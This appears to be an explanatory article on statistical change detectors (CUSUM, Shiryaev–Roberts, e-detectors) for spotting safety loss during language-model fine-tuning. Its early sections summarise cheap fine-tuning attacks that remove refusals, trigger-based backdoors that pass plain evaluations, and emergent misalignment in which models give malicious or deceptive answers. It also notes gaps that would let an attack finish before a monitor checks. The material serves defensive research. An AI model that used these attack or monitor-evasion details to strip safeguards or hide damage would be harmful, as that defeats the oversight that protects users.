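# Online statistical alarms for safety degradation during fine-tuning runs

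## Why a fine-tuning run might need an alarm

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on a new dataset or a new reward. Companies use it to adapt a general language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, to a narrower job like answering customers' questions or writing code in a house style. It can also weaken the model's safety behaviour, especially its refusal to help with seriously harmful requests, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. An online statistical alarm is designed to catch this loss during training. It measures the model at intervals, accumulates evidence that something has changed and signals once that evidence crosses a threshold fixed in advance. Its designer can say beforehand how often it will give false alarms and roughly how long it will take to react to a real change, which is its advantage over having an engineer glance at a graph.

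### How fine-tuning works

A language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to turn a text into probabilities for the next word or word fragment. Training changes the weights in small optimiser steps. At each step, the software draws a batch of examples, computes a loss that measures how badly the model's predictions fit them, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at some step. Anyone who has one can query the model as it was at that step or restart training from there.

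In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the answer that the model should learn to give. If θ stands for the original weights and Δθ for the change, the run looks for the Δθ that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where xᵢ is a prompt, aᵢ its answer and p the probability that the model assigns to that answer. Nothing in this sum refers to refusals, so unless the examples happen to include some, the run has no direct reason to preserve them. Reinforcement fine-tuning supplies no answers at all. The model writes its own, a grader (a program or another model) scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

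Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes them and trains small added matrices instead. Where the original model has a weight matrix W, the adapted one uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA,

where B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α sets the scale. For a square W with 4,096 rows and r = 16, the two small matrices hold about 131,000 numbers between them, against nearly 17 million in W. That makes LoRA cheap, and many of the experiments on safety loss use it.

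### How a run loses safety

Later work on the subject routinely starts from an experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on various datasets and tested the resulting models on 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

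| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 covertly harmful examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions), 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions), 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The covertly harmful examples contained no toxic language. They trained the model to present itself as a wholly obedient assistant, and the obedience carried over to harmful requests. The attack with ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On Llama-2 it took five optimiser steps, so the run would have ended before a monitor scheduled to start at step 25 took any measurements.

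Poisoning is a different threat, in which someone slips a few bad examples into an otherwise good dataset. The usual aim is a backdoor, meaning misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that adding clean data does little to weaken the attack. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, so a poisoned model can pass an ordinary evaluation.

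Fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a model's safety even without an attacker. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with harmlessness. The effect also occurs in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight newer chat models using five harmless datasets. In 84 of these versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B started at 0.7%. After fine-tuning on each of three general-instruction datasets, its rate was between 34% and 59% with LoRA and between 54% and 84% with full fine-tuning.

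The same experiment shows that the dataset alone is a poor predictor of the outcome. A set of school maths problems barely changed refusals in seven of the eight models but raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in the eighth. Runs that differed only in their random seed typically ended about 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart. In four of the forty pairings of model and dataset, only some seeds crossed the 10-point line. Inspecting the data could not have told those runs apart, which is probably the best reason to measure the run itself.

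A run can also damage more than refusals. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow harmful task. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), Betley's group fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. They also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers.

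It is unclear how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models found it under both random seeds in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) trained models on human answers to chemistry questions and found some broad misalignment even with the highest-voted answers, though more with the most downvoted, so the border between emergent misalignment and plain erosion of safety may not be sharp.

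In Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o results, the model trained on insecure code scored 26.9% on a test of deception, while a twin trained on secure code scored 50.0%. The two models refused 98.1% and 99.0% of a standard set of harmful requests, so an alarm that tracked only refusals would have had almost nothing to detect.

### What other safeguards leave open

The most obvious precaution is to filter the data before training. Qi and colleagues ran 100 harmful instructions from their own attack through three moderation tools of the time, which flagged 17%, 4% and 6% of them. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100, so a capable filter can catch openly harmful examples. But neither the tools nor GPT-4 flagged the obedient-assistant examples, and a dataset like Alpaca contains nothing harmful for a filter to find.

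Another approach alters the training method. The simplest version adds examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. In Qi and colleagues' tests, 100 such examples cut the harmfulness rate after the openly harmful attack from 91.8% to 23.0%, but adding 1,000 to Alpaca cut it only from 31.8% to 22.1%. More elaborate versions change the loss. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works on attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier token counts. Many heads tend to concentrate their attention on a single token, and the method penalises those that do this more on harmful answers than on refusals. It left 5% to 11% fewer harmful answers on average than six earlier defences. Methods of this kind make damage less likely but don't detect whether it occurred in a particular run, which still requires a separate measurement.

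Evaluating the finished model is the most direct check, and no alarm replaces it. It can catch much of the erosion described above, but only after the provider has paid for the whole run, and it doesn't show when the erosion occurred. It can also miss a backdoor. Qi and colleagues built a model whose harmfulness rate was 4.2% on plain prompts and 63.3% when the prompts included a trigger. An online alarm that tested every checkpoint with the same plain prompts would miss the trigger too, so this weakness is not a reason to add one.

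Some damage from fine-tuning may be easy to repair. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for auditing and repairing fine-tuned models, includes a patch that edits a damaged checkpoint in seconds without further training. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suppressed emergent misalignment almost entirely with 120 examples of secure code. If repair always worked this well, an early signal would save little beyond computing time. But Wang and colleagues say their result covers only this specific kind of misalignment, and a provider has to discover the damage before repairing it.

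### What an alarm could add

An alarm could stop a run before the harm is done. Schreiber and Goldstein offer the best evidence that stopping early is often worthwhile. They saved checkpoints throughout 40-step runs on insecure code and compared them with checkpoints from runs on secure code. Seven combinations of model and seed developed emergent misalignment. In five of these, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. No model trained on reckless medical advice had such a checkpoint, presumably because the task and the harm were too similar.

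These figures overstate how well a real alarm would do. Schreiber and Goldstein chose each checkpoint in hindsight, working backwards from the end of the run, and had a harmless twin run for comparison. A live detector would have neither advantage. A checkpoint with "no significant misalignment" can also still be unsafe. Under system prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the twin trained on secure code.

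After an alarm, the provider could also roll back to a safe checkpoint. Automated fine-tuning systems already do something similar for accuracy. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that retrains small models repeatedly and discards a new version if it scores lower than the last. In one case, adding 17 examples lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 98.5%, and the system restored the previous version. Rolling back for safety is harder because a detector needs time to gather evidence, so the last checkpoint before the alarm may already be degraded. The provider therefore also needs to estimate when the decline began.

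Stopping and rolling back do not strictly require an alarm, because anyone who saves checkpoints can test them all after the run and keep a good one. An online alarm saves the computation that would have gone into the rest of the run, which matters more for longer runs. Its designer also has to account for repeated testing, because an ordinary significance test applied at every checkpoint will eventually flag a healthy run.

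Finally, the time of an alarm might help to locate the cause, by pointing to the batches that came shortly before it. The examples in those batches could then be scored with a method from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They build one direction in weight space that leads from the original model towards a harmful one and another that leads towards a safer one. For every training example they compute the small update that it would cause on its own, and they score the example by how much further the update points in the harmful direction than in the safe one. They scored whole datasets and did not search the batches before an alarm, so the combination is only a suggestion. They also found that, with harmless data, the weights drift towards the harmful direction cumulatively over the run, and when damage accumulates in this way there may be no single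 batch responsible. Localisation looks more promising when bad examples arrive together than when they are shuffled through the dataset.

### From factory inspection to language models

The statistical idea is much older than language models. An inspector who samples items from a production line wants to know quickly when a machine has slipped out of adjustment, but cannot halt the line for every defective item. In 1954, E. S. Page's "Continuous Inspection Schemes" proposed accumulating evidence from item to item, the principle behind the detector now known as CUSUM. The trade-off between false alarms and delay has been central to the field ever since.

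Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes to bring these methods to language models. Each interaction with a model yields a score Zₜ, which might reflect accuracy, calibration or refusal behaviour. A detector combines the scores so far into a statistic Wₜ, and the alarm time is

τ = inf{t ≥ 1 : Wₜ(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b},

the first moment at which the statistic exceeds a threshold b. The choice of b controls how often the alarm sounds under normal conditions. An alarm could then lead to recalibration, human review or the suspension of a feature.

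Xie's article is a contribution to a discussion in a statistics journal and reports no experiment. It also concerns deployed systems, where the danger comes from new kinds of users, a model update or a changed source of documents. A deployed system has a period of normal behaviour that can serve as the reference, and a lasting departure from it is grounds for suspicion. But fine-tuning changes the weights at every step by design, so the reference has to come from runs that changed the model without making it less safe.

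## What counts as a change during training

The designer of a change detector first has to describe the measurements to expect when nothing has changed. This is fairly simple for a factory machine, which is in adjustment until some moment and out of adjustment afterwards. Statisticians call that moment the change-point. Fine-tuning fits this pattern less well because the model changes at every step, and in several of the most common safety failures, no particular event marks the moment when the failure begins.

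### The formal definition

Let X₁, X₂, … be the values of the monitored statistic at successive checkpoints or batches, such as the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write the change-point as ν. Values up to and including X_ν follow a distribution P from an acceptable class, and later values follow a distribution Q from a bad class. If no change ever happens, ν = ∞. If the values follow Q from the start, ν = 0.

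The values need not be independent or identically distributed, and the time of the change, ν, may depend on earlier values. This suits a training run, where each checkpoint is trained from the previous one. Shin and colleagues' guarantees about false alarms hold under all these conditions, but their analysis of delay generally also assumes that the values after ν are independent of the earlier ones.

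Under this definition, a run that was bad from the start (ν = 0) is also statistically indistinguishable from a run for which Q is normal (ν = ∞), because both streams follow Q from the start. Only the designer's decision about which distributions are acceptable separates the two.

### Four ways for a run to go wrong

Suppose a customer uploads 10,000 examples, the software trains on them in order in batches of 100, and examples 5,001 to 6,000 are harmful. Any statistic computed from the batches then has a change-point after step 50 and changes back after step 60. A statistic computed from the model's answers may react later and stay high after the harmful block ends.

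Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on financial advice in three phases, either safe–risky–safe or risky–safe–risky, with switches near steps 700 and 1,400. At intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions and counted the misaligned answers. The rate jumped as soon as risky training began. It fell sharply after about 40 examples of safe advice, and at first it seemed to stay low even when the risky advice returned. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, a model that had recovered could become misaligned again. So a block of bad data can produce a near-textbook change-point, but how long the damage lasts may depend on superficial details such as answer length.

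**Harmful examples shuffled throughout.** Training software usually shuffles the data, so every batch is a draw from the same mixture,

(1 − π) P_clean + π P_harmful,

where π is the harmful share. If π is 10% and a batch holds 128 examples, about 13 of them are harmful on average, and the chance of a batch with none is 0.9¹²⁸, or roughly one in 700,000. Batch 50 looks just like batch 1. Such a mixture can still do serious damage: *How Much of Your Data Can Suck? (2025)* reports a dramatic drop in both safety and task performance when only 10% of the examples used to fine-tune GPT-4o were incorrect.

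Shuffled data therefore have no change-point for a detector to find. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) states the general point that an immediate change "is indistinguishable from the no-change law". A detector that estimates its baseline from the opening batches will include the harmful examples in it, and waiting longer does not help. The baseline has to come from outside the run, for instance from the original model or from earlier healthy runs. The right tool may then be a sequential test that starts at step 0 and checks whether the run is acceptable, rather than whether it has changed.

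A model's answers to a probe set can get worse during a shuffled run even though the batches look the same throughout, because the weights at step 0 are still the original ones and training then changes them. No event in the data can be used to date this decline.

**Slow erosion on harmless data.** Fine-tuning can erode safety even when the data contains no bad examples to detect. *When Safety Routing Breaks (2026)* describes full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples chosen because their gradients (the weight changes they would produce) conflicted least with safety. The resulting models complied with more than 52% of harmful requests in every condition. Avoiding the most conflicting examples cut compliance from 83.00% to 54.20% in one condition but did not preserve safety.

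Safety may not decline steadily either. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency (2025)*, models trained on their own answers became safer after one pass through the data but ended slightly less safe than they began. A detector that took its baseline from the end of the first pass would have counted the loss of this temporary gain as damage.

When safety erodes gradually, the change-point depends on a chosen threshold and is the first training step beyond it. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning (2026)* sets the threshold at 6% misaligned answers. An alarm just before a run crosses the threshold therefore counts as false, and all five false alarms in the paper's held-out test came from runs that crossed it later.

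In a **threshold effect**, the data never change and the model looks healthy for a good part of the run before its behaviour shifts. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems (2026)* summarises two findings of this kind from 2025. Turner and colleagues found that models learn the weight directions responsible for misalignment in a narrow window of steps. Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour shifts well after the gradient norm peaks, which would make the peak a useful early warning.

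Rao and colleagues looked for such internal signs and could not reproduce them reliably. They saw a sharp turn in the path of the LoRA weights near step 200, but it did not coincide with the rise in misalignment, and the later phases contained many turns whether the model was getting better or worse. They tested only one model, so the earlier findings may well hold for other models. For now, a monitor cannot rely on an internal event to mark when behaviour shifts.

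### Harmful change and any change

Saha and Ramdas distinguish two versions of the detection problem. In the partitioned version, the designer specifies non-overlapping acceptable and bad classes of distributions in advance, and the detector looks for a change from one class to the other. In the non-partitioned version, which their own detectors address, any shift from one distribution to another counts. The non-partitioned version is useful when the designer does not know which way a quantity might move.

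A detector that flags any change would mostly produce correct but useless alarms on a fine-tuning run. The training loss falls, the model's style moves towards the examples, and internal quantities drift, including the direction in the model's activations associated with refusal. All of these changes are real, and some are the purpose of the run. Rao and colleagues measured gradients in a run that switched from risky to safe data and back, and the size of the gradient spiked at both switches, including the one to safer data.

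The null hypothesis, which the detector needs evidence to reject, should therefore be that safety has degraded by at most a stated tolerance, not that nothing has changed. Shin and colleagues illustrate this setup with a basketball team, defining its old form as an average margin of −1 point or worse and its improved form as an average above +1. The gap between them expresses how much improvement counts as significant. The designer of a safety monitor could likewise treat compliance with up to 2% of harmful requests as acceptable and more than 5% as bad. If a model settled between the two, at 3%, the designer could not guarantee that the alarm would stay silent or that it would sound quickly.

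### A test with a tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, provide the best template. They consider a model already in use, whose weights stay fixed while the inputs change. A bounded loss scores each prediction, for example 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the risk is the expected loss. If R_S is the risk on the original (source) data and R_T the risk on the new (target) data, the null hypothesis is

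H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε_tol,

where ε_tol is the tolerance.

The test compares two confidence bounds. From a labelled sample of the original data, the monitor computes an upper bound U_S on R_S, which fails with probability at most δ_S. As new labelled examples arrive, it keeps updating a lower bound L_t on R_T. This bound is time-uniform: the probability that it ever exceeds the true risk, at any time t, is at most δ_T. The alarm sounds when

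L_t > U_S + ε_tol.

If the null hypothesis is true and both bounds hold, then L_t ≤ R_T ≤ R_S + ε_tol ≤ U_S + ε_tol at every t, so the alarm never fires. A false alarm requires at least one of the bounds to fail, so its probability is at most δ_S + δ_T, however long monitoring continues.

Podkopaev and Ramdas showed that the test can ignore harmless shifts. They trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits, fed it corrupted ones and set a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Moving the digits within the image, arguably the mildest corruption to a human eye, was the only one that consistently set off the alarm. The test is also less sensitive than the tolerance alone suggests. In their simulations with 1,000 source examples, the upper bound on the source risk was about 2.5 points above the estimate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound on the new risk therefore had to exceed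 the source estimate by about 7.5 points to set off the alarm.

To apply the test to fine-tuning, one can keep the source of prompts fixed and let the model change, which reverses the original setup. R_S becomes the original model's rate of harmful answers, and R_T the rate at later checkpoints. Podkopaev and Ramdas did not try this. Their test needs true labels, but a safety monitor usually relies on another model to judge the answers, so the guarantee would cover the judge's verdicts rather than actual harm. The monitor should also use new probe prompts at each checkpoint. If it reuses the same ones, its conclusions apply to those prompts and not necessarily to harmful requests in general.

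When risk drifts over time, the test can miss a recent rise because it tracks the running risk, the average of all the expected losses so far. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time for 30 checkpoints and 20% of the time for the next 10. With equal numbers of prompts at each checkpoint, the running risk at the end is 6.5%. If the original rate was 2% and the tolerance is 5 points, the limit is 7%, so the null hypothesis is still true and an alarm would be false, even though the current checkpoint is clearly unsafe. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and sounding the alarm when any of them rejects. This weakens the guarantee from a bound on the chance of ever raising a false alarm to a bound on the average time until one.

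The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of test. Cao and colleagues found that harmless data often weakens refusals considerably, so a designer who calibrated the detector on typical runs with such data would treat serious erosion as normal. The designer has to define a healthy run as one in which safety stayed within the tolerance, whatever the data.

### When misalignment appeared in practice

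The most detailed evidence on timing comes from Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs. Two open models became misaligned under both random seeds, and three others under only one. OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the finished GPT-4o, so the timing evidence covers only open models.

Each run made one pass through 5,400 examples in 43 steps, with a checkpoint about every five steps. To measure alignment, Schreiber and Goldstein had the model complete 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and a second model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They called a checkpoint safe if its scores did not differ significantly (p ≥ 0.05) from those of the twin trained on secure code, and they recorded the last safe checkpoint. They repeated this with reckless medical advice. The table gives the results for the five models that became misaligned on insecure code. A model has two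 entries if it became misaligned with both seeds.

| Model | Insecure code: last safe step (share of task learned) | Medical advice: last safe step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 (93.3%); 8 (100.0%) | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 (98.5%) | none |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 (96.6%); 12 (75.1%) | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 (100.0%) | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 (87.2%) | 2 |

The models fine-tuned on insecure code had learned 93% of the task on average by the last safe checkpoint. The data were uniformly bad from the first batch, so the late appearance of misalignment looks like a threshold effect. In the models fine-tuned on medical advice, misalignment appeared almost at once.

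The last safe step is not a change-point, because a non-significant difference may only mean that the benchmark was too coarse to detect a small decline. The decline probably began earlier than the table suggests. The last safe step also depends on the statistic. The DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run that stayed safe until step 36 on the alignment benchmark had a last safe step of 3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A provider could therefore truthfully say that the run went wrong early or late in training, depending on which benchmark it used.

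These dates also depend on comparison with a twin, which a live monitor could not easily obtain. Training a twin roughly doubles the cost of the run. More fundamentally, it requires a clean version of the customer's dataset, and a provider who knew which examples to replace could have left them out.

A monitor could compare the fine-tuned model with the original model instead of the twin. The measured change would then include the loss of safety that any fine-tuning would have caused, which the comparison with a twin subtracts. This loss can be large. For example, the secure-code twin of DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 22% of the time. A monitor that used the original model might therefore raise the alarm before step 8, which would be the right outcome for a provider who cares about the absolute level of safety.

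Zhang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that misalignment generally appears late in training. In most of their comparisons, it rose logarithmically as the training loss fell, so models that had learned more of the narrow task were also more misaligned. The training data may explain the difference. Their main example is risky financial advice, which, like reckless medical advice, is much closer than insecure code to the harms that the evaluation measures.

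### A predicted shape for the decline

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory that could account for both early and late onset. For a safety skill such as refusing, let Δu be the drop in the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers. For a small change Δθ in the weights,

Δu ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each direction of weight change alters the model's answers. Springer and colleagues assume that F is large in only a few sensitive directions. If θ* stands for the original weights and g for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, then after training time t

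θ(t) − θ* = −t g + (t²/2)(∇g)g + O(t³).

When g points partly along the sensitive directions, the weights move along them in proportion to t, and the damage grows as t². When g is almost perpendicular to them, the first term moves the weights very little along them, and the run seems safe. But the curvature of the loss, which enters through (∇g)g, can bend the path towards the sensitive directions. The movement along them then grows as t², and the damage grows at least as fast as t⁴. Springer and colleagues conclude that a failure that seems sudden is actually smooth, quartic growth in the damage.

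Quartic growth in damage would easily be mistaken for a threshold. If the growth stayed quartic for a whole run of 40 steps, the damage would be 0.16% of its final size at step 8, 6% at step 20 and 41% at step 32. The damage would cross the tolerance at some step, but the run would not change from one regime to another at any point.

The measured timings only partly fit a quartic curve. Llama-3.1-70B ended 2.06 points below its twin on the ten-point scale. On a quartic curve, the gap at step 28, its last safe checkpoint, would have been about 0.5 points, small enough for the benchmark to miss. DeepSeek-V3.1 fits less well. In one run it ended 3.06 points below its twin, so a quartic curve that held to the end of the run would put the gap at 0.03 points by step 13. But Schreiber and Goldstein found a significant difference at the first checkpoint after step 8, and their plot shows a sharp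 fall from there.

This does not refute the theory, which covers only an early part of training, of unspecified length, and describes log-probabilities rather than a judge's scores. The theory also idealises training as a continuous flow and assumes the original model is already optimal at every safety skill. Springer and colleagues have not tested the t⁴ law themselves. They measured harm in finished models, and their score for overlap with the sensitive directions did not clearly track harm under LoRA, the fine-tuning method Schreiber and Goldstein used.

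The distinction between the two growth rates may be the more useful part for a monitor. Training on reckless medical advice plausibly moves the weights along sensitive directions from the first step, although nobody has measured this in those runs. In the runs that had a safe checkpoint, the last one came between steps 1 and 4, so a monitor that first measured at step 5 would have been too late.

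## How sequential detectors turn measurements into an alarm

The main detectors differ mostly in how they combine each new measurement with the evidence so far.

Suppose a fine-tuning run has 40 checkpoints. At each one, the monitor draws 50 new harmful prompts at random from a large pool and counts the failures, which are prompts the model does not refuse. A healthy model fails on 2% of such prompts and a degraded model on 10%, so the average count is one failure per checkpoint before the change and five afterwards. The counts vary by chance, however, and the two ranges overlap. A healthy checkpoint produces three or more failures about 8% of the time, and a degraded one produces two or fewer about 11% of the time.

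### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is for a degraded model and for a healthy one. A failure has probability 0.10 in one case and 0.02 in the other, so its ratio is 5. For a refusal the ratio is 0.90/0.98, or about 0.918. Ratios for independent prompts multiply, so their logarithms add. A failure adds ln 5 = 1.61 to the evidence for a change, and a refusal subtracts 0.085. A checkpoint with k failures therefore contributes

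ℓ = 1.61k − 0.085(50 − k) ≈ 1.695k − 4.258,

which is positive from three failures upwards.

On average, a healthy checkpoint contributes −2.6 and a degraded one +4.2. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that the average contribution is always negative before the change and positive after it, when it equals the KL divergence between the two distributions. A detector therefore only has to check whether the accumulated evidence has started to rise.

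### From a sequential test to CUSUM

The simplest way to combine the contributions is to add them up from the first checkpoint, Sₙ = ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ, and raise an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. This is a sequential test. Abraham Wald's original version, from the 1940s, could also end by accepting the healthy hypothesis. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes newer tests that keep running instead, which suits a monitor better. With the threshold at ln(1/α), a run that stays healthy has a probability of at most α of ever setting off the alarm.

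A sequential test suits a run that is bad from the start, but it is slow to detect degradation that begins late. After 20 healthy checkpoints the sum is around −51, and it would then take about 12 degraded checkpoints just to bring it back to zero.

CUSUM cancels this debt. Its recursion is

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ), with W₀ = 0,

and the alarm sounds when Wₙ reaches a threshold b. *Testing randomness* (2019) gives the usual interpretation, a sequential test that starts afresh whenever its evidence runs out. Equivalently, Wₙ is the evidence counted from whichever starting point makes the case for a change look strongest. Setting b = ln(1/α) guarantees an ARL of at least 1/α, for a reason that the betting argument below makes clear. For an ARL of 1,000 checkpoints, or 25 healthy runs of 40, b is 6.91.

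The table follows a run in which the model degrades after checkpoint 5. The last column belongs to the Shiryaev–Roberts detector, described below.

| Checkpoint | Failures out of 50 | Evidence ℓ | CUSUM W | Shiryaev–Roberts R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2.56 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0 | −4.26 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 3 | +0.83 | 0.83 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 1 | −2.56 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 2 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 5 | +4.22 | 4.22 | 103 |
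| 7 | 2 | −0.87 | 3.35 | 43.8 |
| 8 | 5 | +4.22 | 7.56 | 3,030 |

The three failures at checkpoint 3 raise W slightly, and the next checkpoint cancels that increase. Checkpoint 6 raises W to 4.22, which is not enough for an alarm. Checkpoint 7 looks healthy by chance but lowers W only a little. Checkpoint 8 then raises W past the alarm threshold of 6.91, although no single checkpoint was extreme enough to trigger the alarm by itself.

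The same calculation works on the raw counts. At each checkpoint, the detector subtracts 2.5 (which engineers call the slack) from the number of failures and adds the result to a running total that never falls below zero. It sounds the alarm when the total reaches about 4.1. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this form to spot prompts that a program has optimised to break a model's safeguards. Its detector accumulates a standardised score of the model's uncertainty about each successive token (word or word fragment) of the user's prompt. Because this score is not a likelihood ratio, ln(1/α) has no special meaning as a threshold, and the threshold has to come from calibration.

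The same paper gives the standard rule for dating a change, which is to take the last reset before the alarm. In the table, W was last at zero at checkpoint 5, so a provider would correctly roll back to that checkpoint. This estimate can be off by a few checkpoints in either direction, so a cautious provider would test the chosen checkpoint with more prompts before resuming from it.

CUSUM requires both failure rates in advance, and its optimality results assume that those rates are correct and the measurements are independent. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) recount in *Quickest Change Detection* that Page wanted a scheme that was easy to use and did not set out to prove it optimal. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM is nearly optimal when false alarms are rare. In 1986, George Moustakides showed that it is exactly optimal by the usual worst-case standard, meaning that no detector with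 the same ARL has a shorter average delay in the worst case.

### Shiryaev–Roberts

CUSUM counts only the most suspicious starting point. The Shiryaev–Roberts detector adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them. Its recursion is

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) · exp(ℓₙ), with R₀ = 0,

and the alarm sounds when Rₙ reaches 1/α. It needs the same two failure rates as CUSUM. At checkpoint 8 in the table, R is 3,030, while the CUSUM statistic on the same scale is exp(7.56), or about 1,920. The difference comes from the other starting points, mainly checkpoints 3 and 5, that also make a change look plausible.

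The Shiryaev–Roberts detector comes from a Bayesian rule by Albert Shiryaev, who assumed that a change has a fixed prior probability ρ of occurring at each step if it has not occurred already. The rule computes the probability that the change has happened, given the data so far, and raises an alarm when this is high enough. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that Shiryaev–Roberts is the limit of this rule as ρ approaches zero. A provider with records of thousands of runs might prefer to estimate ρ and use the Bayesian version, but the false-alarm rate would then depend on future customers behaving like past ones.

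### Testing by betting

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, as described so far, assume that a healthy model fails at exactly 2%, but a real one might fail at 1% at one checkpoint and 1.8% at the next. Ramdas and colleagues present a framework for evidence that allows for this variation, in which a sceptic bets against the claim that nothing is wrong.

Before each prompt, the sceptic buys tickets at $1 each. A ticket may pay different amounts for a failure and a refusal, but if the model is healthy, its expected payoff must not exceed its price. In the example, a ticket could pay $5 for a failure and $0.918 for a refusal. At a failure rate of 2% the expected payoff is

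0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1.00,

so the bet is fair. At any lower rate the sceptic loses money on average. These payoffs are just the likelihood ratios. A sceptic who starts with $1 and reinvests everything will therefore have a fortune equal to the product of all the ratios so far. If the model has degraded to 10%, a checkpoint with five failures multiplies that fortune by 68.

A large fortune is evidence against the claim because fair bets rarely produce one. Under Ville's inequality (1939), a gambler who makes only fair or unfavourable bets has a probability of at most α of ever multiplying the starting money by 1/α. The sceptic can therefore check the fortune after every prompt and stop at any time without weakening this bound, unlike the user of an ordinary significance test.

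An e-process extends the idea to a whole class of healthy distributions. The sceptic plays a separate game against each distribution in the class, and the e-process never exceeds the fortune in the worst of these games. Formally, it is a sequence of non-negative numbers Eₙ such that

E[E_τ] ≤ 1

for every healthy distribution and every stopping time τ, meaning any rule for stopping that uses only the data seen so far. In the running example one set of tickets is enough for the whole class, because a bet that is fair at 2% is unfavourable at every lower rate.

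### The e-detector and its guarantee

An e-process tests whether something was wrong from a given starting point, whereas a monitor does not know when the change will come. Shin and colleagues solve this by giving the sceptic one new dollar at every time step and starting a new game with it. The fortune from the game that begins at step j tests whether the data from j onwards still look healthy. Adding up all the fortunes gives a version of Shiryaev–Roberts, and taking the largest gives a version of CUSUM. If Lₙ is the payoff per dollar at step n, the recursions are

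Mₙ = Lₙ · (Mₙ₋₁ + 1) for the sum (e-SR),

Mₙ = Lₙ · max(Mₙ₋₁, 1) for the maximum (e-CUSUM),

with M₀ = 0 in both cases. Each is an e-detector, which means that in a healthy run

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time τ. In money terms, the sceptic has put in τ dollars by time τ and should not expect to hold more than that.

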